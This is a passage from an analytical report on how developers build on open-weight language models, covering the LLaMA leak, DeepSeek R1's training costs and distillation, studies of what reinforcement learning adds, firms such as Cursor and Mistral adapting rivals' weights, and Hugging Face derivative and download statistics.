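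The last row of the table shows that imitation could transfer a narrow skill. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly this way would take an enormous and far more varied set of examples. Using a larger base model, by contrast, steadily improved results. They concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, and that open developers should work on better base models.

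This makes published weights more valuable to a developer that is behind, because it cannot cheaply copy a base model through an API. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company can defend its lead by pretraining a much stronger base model, but is easier to imitate if it adds private examples to an off-the-shelf one.

However, their experiment dates from the spring of 2023 and tested only one simple method on small models. The team noted that reinforcement learning, or a better choice of examples, might do better. Vicuna's five-point gain on MMLU already suggests that "no improvement" did not hold in every case. The study is good evidence against the claims people were making for Alpaca and Vicuna, but it doesn't show much about what distillation can do in 2026.

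### What the leak itself changed

Meta had intended to share LLaMA's weights widely even without the leak, so the leak was not responsible for everything that followed. By July, Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access (Meta, 2023). Each approved applicant got a complete copy, so with that many applicants the files would probably have leaked sooner or later.

Much of the academic work may not have needed the leak, since the university teams behind Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala were the kind of applicants Meta had invited. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that language-model researchers' public coding activity rose after LLaMA's release. But its count starts on 24 February, the day of the official release, so it cannot separate the effect of the release from that of the leak a week later.

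Hobbyists and independent programmers gained more. They could get the weights immediately without anyone's approval, and they needed a model to make use of programs like llama.cpp. Sernau noted that Meta could hardly prosecute individuals who experimented at home.

Companies gained the least because a leaked copy gave them no right to sell anything they made from it. Willison predicted in March that, unless Meta relaxed the licence, LLaMA would serve mainly as proof that such models could run on ordinary computers.

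Meta relaxed its access policy in July, when it released Llama 2 free for commercial as well as research use. It cited the demand for the first model and what researchers had built on it. That response may have encouraged the new policy, but there is no evidence that the leak itself caused it. Touvron and colleagues had already said in February that Meta planned to release larger models, and the senators' complaint gave Meta a reason to be more cautious. On this evidence, the leak gave individuals unrestricted access about four and a half months early.

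Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests for Llama 2 in a week, whereas the first LLaMA took almost five months to attract 100,000. The comparison leaves out everyone who downloaded the first model through the torrent, whom nobody counted.

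## What a developer gains from another developer's weights

Anyone who downloads a strong model gets the result of a training run that may have cost millions of dollars. How much that helps depends on how they use the model, and some of the benefit comes from the technical report alone.

### Ways to build on a published model

The simplest way to adapt another developer's model is to fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers. This produces much the same model with a new manner or speciality, as with Alpaca and Vicuna. It takes little text compared with pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, describes a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. That makes 4.3 billion tokens, which is a lot for fine-tuning but only about 0.03% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, the model underneath R1.

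Continued pretraining uses ordinary text instead of requests and answers, usually from a field or language in which the base model is weak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical size of 100 to 500 billion tokens, with extra mathematics, science and code. Pretraining V3 took DeepSeek 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At that rate, continued pretraining of a similar model would take 18,000 to 90,000 GPU-hours, or $36,000 to $180,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The resulting base model knows the new material but may get worse at whatever the new text leaves out. Mixing in some general text reduces this loss.

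A developer can also change the size of the model before training it further:

- Pruning removes the layers or connections that contribute least. The damaged model then needs more training, often with the original as its teacher, and ends up smaller and cheaper to run.
- Depth up-scaling makes a model taller. Take two copies of a model with 32 layers, drop the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stack them. The result has 48 layers and works poorly until continued pretraining repairs the join.
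- Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. The developer copies one block in each layer several times, adds a router and trains until the copies specialise. Total parameters grow much faster than the number active for each token.

All three save the developer from starting with random weights. When several models share a parent, a developer may be able to skip training altogether. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes making new variants, named Chimera, by combining the weights of DeepSeek models. By then DeepSeek had released six models with the V3 architecture, which gave outsiders plenty of compatible weights to combine.

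Reinforcement learning needs a base, a supply of problems and an automatic way to check answers. It needs no worked solutions. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, 16 in R1's case, and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less probable. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on a base model that can already solve such problems sometimes.

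DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American secondary-school students, but its output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning.

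A published model can also produce training material for another. It generates several answers to each problem, and the developer trains a different model on the correct ones. It can also grade answers, as V3 did for R1 when a fixed rule could not. A closed model's API can do much of this work, but the customer pays by the token, may not see the full reasoning, and may have agreed not to train a competitor. With the weights, a developer can generate as much text as its hardware allows. It can also record the probability of every possible next token, which contains more information than the chosen token alone.

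Finally, a developer can copy the design and train its own weights. The V3 report is detailed enough to make this practical. For example, it explains how DeepSeek handles a common problem in mixtures of experts, where the router overuses some experts and neglects others. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, which can harm the model. DeepSeek instead adds a small bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The R1 paper also lists failures, including an attempt to search through solutions step by step as game-playing programs do, so a rival can avoid repeating them.

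A developer can copy another developer's design without the weights. Bostrom wrote about this sharing of ideas in 2016. It saves research, but the developer still has to pay for its own pretraining.

### The computation that a finished base saves

A standard rule estimates how much arithmetic training takes:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters active for each token, and D the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

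C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters by mistake would make the answer 18 times too high. The rule also leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which matters more for long documents.

DeepSeek has published GPU-hours for both models, and prices them at $2 each.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
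|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The V3 stages cost $5.576 million in total, and the R1 stages cost $294,000. Training R1 from random weights cost about $5.86 million, which excludes V3's own post-training because R1 started from V3's base model. A trailing developer who downloads that base model and repeats the remaining stages pays 5% of the $5.86 million.

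This percentage covers only the final training runs. The V3 report excludes earlier research and trial runs, the R1 figures leave out experiments DeepSeek first ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older chips, and neither total includes salaries. V3's post-training also looks cheaper than it was, because DeepSeek used an early R1-series model as a teacher, and the $10,000 doesn't seem to include training it. Excluding the research behind V3 makes the laggard's saving look too small, since the laggard avoids that cost too, but excluding the search for a post-training recipe that works makes the saving look too large, since finding one costs far more than running it once.

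The share saved also depends on how much post-training a developer does. If post-training cost ten times as much as R1's did, downloading the base model would save about 65% of the total. Moonshot AI's heavier post-training of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the best open models now get more post-training, so 95% is best read as a figure for early 2025.

### Teaching R1's reasoning to Qwen and Llama

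DeepSeek also tested how much its teacher model could improve other companies' base models. It fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on the 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt, averaged over repeated tries. MATH-500 tests competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

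| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1's examples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1's examples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1's examples | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1's examples | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
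| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1's examples | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Full R1 training | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, training on examples from R1 beat reinforcement learning on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek went through the examples two or three times, which by the 6ND rule takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations for this model, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining. At the same price and efficiency as V3's pretraining, that would cost about $3,000. The figure excludes the cost of creating R1, but DeepSeek gave R1 away, so a developer trying to catch up would not have to pay that cost.

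These results look very different from those of the failed attempts to imitate ChatGPT in 2023. R1's examples included the reasoning as well as the answer, and for reasoning problems DeepSeek had discarded attempts that reached the wrong answer. The gains were still uneven. The smallest Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME (28.9 against 9.3) but trailed it on GPQA Diamond (33.8 against 49.9). Long worked solutions can teach a small model to do competition mathematics without giving it the broad scientific knowledge of a large one.

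The Llama models learned from R1 about as well as Qwen models of similar size, at least at 7 and 8 billion parameters. The results of reinforcement learning have depended much more on the base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the company had to move to larger ones. It later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% against 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version, so size cannot be the only factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites an experiment in which one reinforcement-learning recipe worked on Qwen and failed entirely on Llama. The guide attributes the difference to text full of worked reasoning in the later stages of Qwen's pretraining.

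### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, a developer that is behind can turn a mediocre base model into a leading one, given good training problems and enough computing power. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits how good the result can be, and the quality of the base models that rivals publish matters a great deal.

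Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%.

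On a single attempt the model looks hopeless, but the ability is there.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models solved more once the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, which suggests that it had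 acquired abilities its base lacked.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach a correct answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by accident is very hard.

The improvement is still useful, because a customer wants the first answer to be right and usually can't pick out the one good answer among 256. But the evidence suggests that a rival that publishes a base model also gives away most of what this kind of training can bring out.

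*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a stranger result that appeared to support the same view. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but rewarding only certain incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. The incorrect and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

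Part of the explanation was a habit peculiar to Qwen, which often reasoned by writing Python code it had no way to run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with false rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far one update may change a token's probability. They argue that this limit favours behaviour that was already common.

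Critics soon questioned the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with ordinary prompting. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the work, notes that critics put the untrained model's score at 64.3%, while Shao and colleagues had measured 49.4%. If the final scores are right, the higher starting score reduces the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 points to 14.2, about twice the gain from random ones.

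Qwen's pretraining text may also have included popular benchmarks, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. In the original experiment, correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that false rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

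Random rewards can also work outside Qwen, so leaked answers do not explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on meaningless strings of tokens and rewarded it at random. When a one-line instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded each string, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The instruction also specified a format for the final answer, so some of the gain may come from learning to present answers correctly. But the training contained no mathematics, so the ability to solve the problems must already have been in the base model.

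Experiments with small models show that reinforcement learning can sometimes do more. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on invented arithmetic problems with two to ten steps, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved the models' first attempts but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 steps, raised pass@128, including on problems that were longer still. Skills carried over to another subject only if pretraining had included enough of it; 1% of the pretraining data was enough, but 0.1% or less was not.

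Qu (2026) describes a similar boundary in *Primitives and Paths*. A model that can carry out every step of a solution may still never put the steps together during training. It then earns no reward and cannot improve, as in the earlier case of 16 wrong answers. Qu found that a modest number of worked examples could get a model past this point, after which reinforcement learning produced large gains. A lagging developer can get such examples from an open-weight teacher model.

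In the broadest check on released models, *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Where the starting model often ran out of space before answering, most of the change was in whether the model finished. Where the starting model had enough space, the trained model was right more often. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that seemed to belong in this group, only about five (3.5%) held up when Yang took more samples or read the answers. All 20 starting models were already reasoning models, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add.

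On balance, the base model determines much of the outcome. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it can already do occasionally, and adds some ability just beyond that. But these studies use models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly problems with a single checkable answer. Yue and colleagues thought that much longer training, or tasks in which a model acts and sees the results over many turns, might extend a model's abilities further. Developers in 2026 use both, and small experiments with school mathematics can't show how much ability that adds.

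### What the weights leave out

The original developer usually keeps the training data. Nobody can recover the 14.8 trillion training tokens from DeepSeek-V3's weights, and a developer who wants to correct a bias or gap from early in pretraining must work around it afterwards. Other developers also can't easily check what the model was trained on. Researchers had to infer Qwen's exposure to MATH-500 by prompting it with pieces of the test, because they couldn't search the training text, which would have settled the question.

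Engineering skill does not come with the weights either. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs in less than two months and never had to go back to an earlier saved version. It used low-precision arithmetic and custom software that kept the chips working while data moved between them. DeepSeek's report explains these methods, but a team learns to make them work by running large jobs and fixing what breaks. Fine-tuning another company's model gives much less of that practice. The skill built through such practice is the absorptive capacity that Bostrom described.

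Running the model also takes substantial computing power. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights occupy 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, even before allowing memory for users' conversations. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third as many as training on a token. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day would therefore do as much arithmetic every 44 days as DeepSeek did in all of V3's pretraining. Reasoning adds to the computation by increasing the number of tokens generated. On a collection of 2024 competition problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens in all. A small developer can rent capacity from a hosting company, but to compete with the leaders for millions of users it needs computing power on a large scale, which free weights don't provide.

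Downloaded weights also contain only what the original developer had finished by a certain date. V3's knowledge, for example, stops in July 2024. The original developer keeps the data, team and unpublished experiments it will use to build the next model, which it may decide not to release. A laggard that only post-trains other developers' base models can stay close to the best open model as long as someone keeps publishing. If the releases stop, it has to pay for its own pretraining or keep improving an aging base.

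## Which companies built on which open models

Companies rarely advertise that a product is built on a competitor's model. Leaks, curious users and reporters revealed several of the best-known cases, and some companies then confirmed them. The cases below fall into three grades: the developer has admitted using the other model, outsiders have shown it from technical evidence, or the developer disputes it.

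### Bases that companies have acknowledged

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it soon appeared on 4chan. In most hobbyists' tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model the French company Mistral AI had published, according to The Decoder. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He said Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, VentureBeat reported. The training finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B. Meta had published Llama 2 only that July, so Mistral took about ten weeks to turn a rival's weights into a model it could offer customers.

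NVIDIA includes "Llama" in the names of models it builds on Llama, as Llama's licence requires. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, from October 2024, is a Llama model that NVIDIA trained further. For a later model, NVIDIA pruned the largest Llama 3.1 from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion. NVIDIA also pretrains its own Nemotron models, so "Nemotron" in a name does not by itself mean a model is based on Llama.

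The best-documented case is Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with AI agents. In March 2026 it launched the coding model Composer 2. After users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

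Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose its base model. Cursor compared three Chinese models on private tests. These measured how well each model answered factual questions about software libraries, how many errors it made when reproducing a file after a long series of edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's own source code.

| Candidate | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | File-tracking error (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
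|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek's model did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored scores on coding-agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can drastically change those skills. It wanted a base model with knowledge that would be harder to add later.

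Cursor then continued the model's pretraining, mostly on code, before using reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in its editor. A Cursor executive told users that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base, so Cursor used roughly three times as much as Moonshot had. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5, released that May on the same base, raised Cursor's share to 85%, nearly six times the base's share. For DeepSeek's R1, a free base would have saved about 95% of the training cost. Cursor saved a much smaller share, but its later spending did not change the amount it saved by not pretraining the base itself.

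Composer 2 also adds to the evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates new ability, because both its average score and its best result over several attempts rose during training. Yue and colleagues got a contrary result, but in much smaller models and only when they allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem.

### How outsiders detect a borrowed base

When two models have the same architecture and dimensions, anyone with both sets of weights can compare them one by one. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays very close to its base. Models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers. A close match across billions of weights is almost conclusive evidence that two models share an origin.

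Other files give weaker evidence that one model was built on another. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a numbered list, and a model's first layer stores separate weights for each number on that list. A developer that reuses the weights therefore usually keeps the tokenizer too, but developers also copy good tokenizers without the weights. A configuration file gives the number of layers, their widths and the name of the design, and two unrelated models can share all of these.

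Yi, a model from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, uses Llama's architecture but not Meta's weights, so it can be mistaken for a model built on Llama. In November 2023 a developer pointed out the shared architecture and that two groups of weights had been renamed. 01.AI acknowledged this and agreed to restore the standard names, but said it had trained the weights itself from scratch. Using Meta's design let existing Llama software run Yi.

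Two models are difficult to compare directly if the developer has changed the size of one or rearranged its parts. Investigators then compare summary statistics, as they did in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei published this 72-billion-parameter model on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub linking it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A developer could in principle turn a 14-billion-parameter model into a larger mixture of experts, a process called upcycling.

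HonestAGI looked at attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. It measured how widely the attention weights are spread in every layer, which gives each model a profile from its first layer to its last. It then calculated the correlation between profiles, a number that is 1 when two profiles rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

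Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the spreads in layer i of the two models, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Zhang (2025) reports an r of 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen.

A high correlation can arise without copying. Suppose the spread in each layer of a four-layer model is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in another model it is 2, 3, 5 and 6. The values differ at every layer, but r is 0.99 because both profiles rise with depth. Real models with similar designs and training methods may share such trends. A profile also reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers. Interpreting a score of 0.927 requires knowing how often models with no common ancestor score that high.

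HonestAGI also found a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code. This shows that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, which is separate from the weights. Open-source licences generally require anyone who reuses code to keep such notices, so this is consistent with legitimate reuse.

Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reported that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the usual standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. A press summary in ETO's *China's AI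 Action Plan* (2025) says a former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen. The claim adds some weight to the accusation, but the case remains disputed. Saved versions from early in Pangu's training would be much better evidence than either side has offered.

None of these methods works on a closed model, because outsiders cannot inspect its weights. In Cursor's case, the only evidence users had was a stray name. Distillation is even harder to detect, because the new model has its own weights.

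### Meta and its rivals' open models

Among the companies with the resources to compete for first place, only Meta has acknowledged learning from other developers' open models. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was training a model codenamed Avocado with the help of Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*. Meta released the model in April 2026 as Muse Spark. A spokesperson told reporters that Meta, like others in the industry, used distillation to "learn from openly available AI models and improve our own" (Quartz, 2026), but did not name the models.

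Accounts differ on which OpenAI models Meta used. Gao and Chen, in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, refer to OpenAI's proprietary systems instead of gpt-oss, though Meta's phrase "openly available" fits gpt-oss better. They also note that nobody has established which Qwen model Meta used. All of these accounts describe other models as a source of training material, and none suggests that Meta started from another company's weights. How much that material contributed to Muse Spark is unknown.

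| Developer and model | Existing model | What the developer used | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, "Miqu" (2023) | Llama 2 | Weights | Admitted after a leak |
| 01.AI, Yi (2023) | Llama | Design only | Shown by technical evidence, then admitted |
| NVIDIA, Llama-Nemotron models (from 2024) | Llama 3.1 and later | Weights | Admitted in the name |
| Huawei, Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | Qwen2.5-14B | Weights, according to its accusers | Disputed |
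| Cursor, Composer 2 and 2.5 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | Weights | Admitted after users noticed |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Reportedly Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss | Outputs | Distillation admitted, names from press reports |

### From Llama to Qwen

These cases involve a few well-known companies. For everyone else, the best record is Hugging Face, where people who upload a derivative can tag the model it came from. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used these tags to track derivatives of about 1,500 language models. They excluded derivatives with five downloads or fewer, and copies that someone had merely converted to run on a home computer.

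The most common base for new derivatives has changed twice, from Mistral's models to Meta's and then to Qwen. Mistral's models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, soon after the release of Llama 3.1, and fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% over roughly the same period. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's first month as the most popular base to June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam, so the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 is a more reliable starting point. Qwen held at least 40% of new derivatives from May 2025 onward.

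The change was quick for something that companies and programmers build tools around. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of the market to argue that experience with one family of models makes it cheaper to keep adapting that family, which discourages switching. The cost of switching can't have been very high for people who publish derivatives. Some users did stay with Llama, which kept about a tenth of new derivatives despite few recent releases.

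Hugging Face's own totals are larger because it counts more broadly. In its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, it counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, and 82,506 for Google's models. New Qwen derivatives were appearing at 180 to 210 a day. According to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by Hugging Face's autumn report, about what that daily rate would produce.

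Alibaba claimed far more derivatives, over 300,000, in a statement to Fortune (2026), along with 3 billion downloads in six months. It may be including other websites, but without a published method its figure is hard to compare with Hugging Face's.

### Downloads by country

Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in downloads, though estimates of the lead differ widely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face's internal records, counting each user at most once a day per model. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, citing the same project, gives 44.2% and 27.9%. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gives 41% and 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning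 the open source AI race*.

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | AI models of all kinds created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder, on the same project | Popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| daily.dev, on Hugging Face's report | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, total by March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

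The percentages in the last row are Lambert and Brand's totals of 1.15 billion and 723 million downloads, each divided by the combined 2.04 billion for China, the United States and Europe.

Much of the difference comes from how each estimate counts copies. Groups such as LM Studio's community account repackage popular models in formats that run on ordinary computers, and three such groups had over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. If someone downloads a repackaged Qwen model, a researcher can credit either Alibaba or the repackager. The 17.1% figure is based on who uploaded each file, so it leaves out many downloads of Chinese models. It also includes image and speech models, many of which are downloaded from online communities and unaffiliated individuals. Lambert and Brand leave such uploaders out, which makes the national shares larger. All four estimates put China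 ahead, and that ranking is more reliable than the size of the lead in any of them.

### What the counts miss

Hugging Face's download figures count requests for files, and automated tests generate many of these. For example, the program vLLM fetches a small Meta model from 2022 whenever its developers test their code, though hardly anyone still uses the model. A company, by contrast, can download a model once, store it and serve millions of customers with it. The figures also leave out downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site that distributes many of the same models.

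In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads because they are cheap to run and test. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models of OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Qwen is the most popular base overall, but a company that wants to build something near the frontier is more likely to consider the larger models on Cursor's shortlist.

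Derivative counts have a more serious gap because they include only published models. Composer 2 is probably the most commercially important derivative of Kimi K2.5, but Cursor keeps its weights private. Miqu's weights were also private until they leaked. A student's small experiment counts as one derivative if the student uploads it. The tags are also incomplete because uploaders add them themselves.

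OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, publishes how much text each one handles, which gives a partial record of actual use. Among open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, and DeepSeek alone reached 75.6% in June 2025, far above its share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter data because its customers are unrepresentative and its usage is skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

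Surveys suggest that trying an open model is easier than building a product on one. Mozilla found in 2026 that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but that open models reached production at a rate 12 percentage points lower. Mozilla attributed this gap more to the tools for running open models than to the models' ability.

### Who used other companies' weights most

Hobbyists, online communities and researchers are the most numerous users of open-weight models. In the latest round of three major AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to Hugging Face's autumn report. Most of this work does not compete with the leading AI companies, but it gives any developer more methods to copy.

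Start-ups and firms that sell applications have benefited most clearly from open models. Mistral used a strong open model to serve its first customers while it was still building its own, and Cursor used one to offer a competitive coding model without first paying for pretraining. Both treated this as a temporary step. Mistral soon released its own models, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that by mid-2026 Cursor was training new ones from scratch on hardware from SpaceX. NVIDIA, by contrast, is a very large company that adapted Llama while also training its own models.

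There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has built a flagship model on another company's open weights. They have little reason to, because their own base models are usually stronger than anything they could download. Among companies with comparable resources, Meta came closest, but it used other models' outputs. Some cases have surely stayed hidden, since a company with a closed model can keep its base secret unless someone leaks it or makes a mistake. But the known cases suggest that open weights have mostly helped companies enter the market or move up within it, and that companies competing for first place have seldom started from them.

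## Why releasing a trailing model can pay

Mistral and Cursor could start quickly because another company had paid for pretraining and then published the result. Companies that publish their models still have to recover their costs. Since 2025, several researchers have used simplified mathematical models of competition to study when giving weights away is profitable. They broadly agree that a company well ahead should keep its best model closed. A company that is behind, or that publishes something weaker than its best, may gain ground on the leader or earn more from its other products.

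### Position relative to the best rival

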